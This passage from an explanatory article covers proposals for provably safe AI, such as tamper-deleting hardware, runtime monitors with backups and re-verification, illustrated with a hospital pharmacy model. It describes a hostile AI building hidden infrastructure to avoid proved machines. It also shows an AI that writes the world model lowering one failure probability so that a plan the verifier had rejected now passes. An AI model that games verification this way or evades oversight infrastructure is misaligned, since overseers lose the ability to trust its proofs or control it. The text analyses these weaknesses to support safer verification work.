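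Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that deletes its secret keys when it detects tampering. This would make interference harder, but any proof that the hardware is secure depends on a model of what an attacker can do.

The world can also change after the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues propose comparing the model's predictions with what happens and switching to a backup system if the two differ. The backup has to take over in time. In the pharmacy, at least 100 doses remain after two failed deliveries in a row, enough for one week. If an emergency supplier needs ten days, an alarm at that point is too late, and the hospital would have to raise it after the first failure.

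Another proposal is to approve a system for a short period and then verify it again. If the chance of a model error is 0.1% per week, a four-week approval has about a 99.6% chance of passing without one. Over 13 such periods in a row, the chance falls to 94.9%, the same as for a single year-long approval. Shorter approvals reduce the yearly risk only if people learn something between them and correct the model.

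A hostile AI system may avoid the proved machines. A commenter suggested that it could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, and Omohundro agreed that this problem was "potentially huge". He said that his designs for a safe future require all AI systems to run on a single proved infrastructure, and that the greatest risk comes before that happens. Moving all AI systems to a single infrastructure requires the kind of international agreement that ARIA now considers less likely. Omohundro described his focus as protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, which is a more modest goal than proving that an advanced AI system will always behave safely.

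### When AI writes the model and the specification

World models for hospitals or power grids would be too large for people to write by hand, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write them as probabilistic programs, which include random events. The resulting world models could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. AI could also draft specifications, criticize them and find cases where two drafts conflict. Tegmark and Omohundro are more cautious. They would let AI help with the specification but give people the final say, and they would not let AI write the proof checker.

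An AI system that writes the world model can make its own plan look safe by changing one number. Suppose the pharmacy's system prefers the cheaper stock of 200 doses, which the verifier rejected. If the system sets the probability of a failed delivery at 0.4% instead of 2%, the proved risk falls to 52 × 0.004² ≈ 0.08%, and the verifier accepts the plan. The proof is valid, and the 0.4% may be an honest estimate based on a good year. To support that estimate with 95% confidence, the hospital would need about 750 deliveries without a failure, which would take more than 14 years.

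Mistakes can also come from the material the AI system works from. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, an AI system reads old software, infers what the software is supposed to do and writes a verified replacement. If the old program rounds every dose down by mistake, the system may conclude that rounding down is intended. The proof would then show that the replacement rounds down, and the error would remain.

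Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and people will have to audit both. In the pharmacy, reviewers could skip the risk scores, which the verifier checks, but they would have to read the definition of running out, the accepted risk, the limits on demand and failed deliveries, and the claim that earlier failures don't matter. ARIA is funding tools to help by pointing out hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

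Reviewers would also have to look for what the model leaves out. The pharmacy's model has no refrigerator, so it can't represent a power cut that spoils all 300 doses at once. Checking each line of the model against the delivery records wouldn't reveal this. A pharmacist could list the ways the hospital has run out of drugs before, and the reviewers could test whether each can happen in the model. If one can't, the proved limit doesn't cover it.
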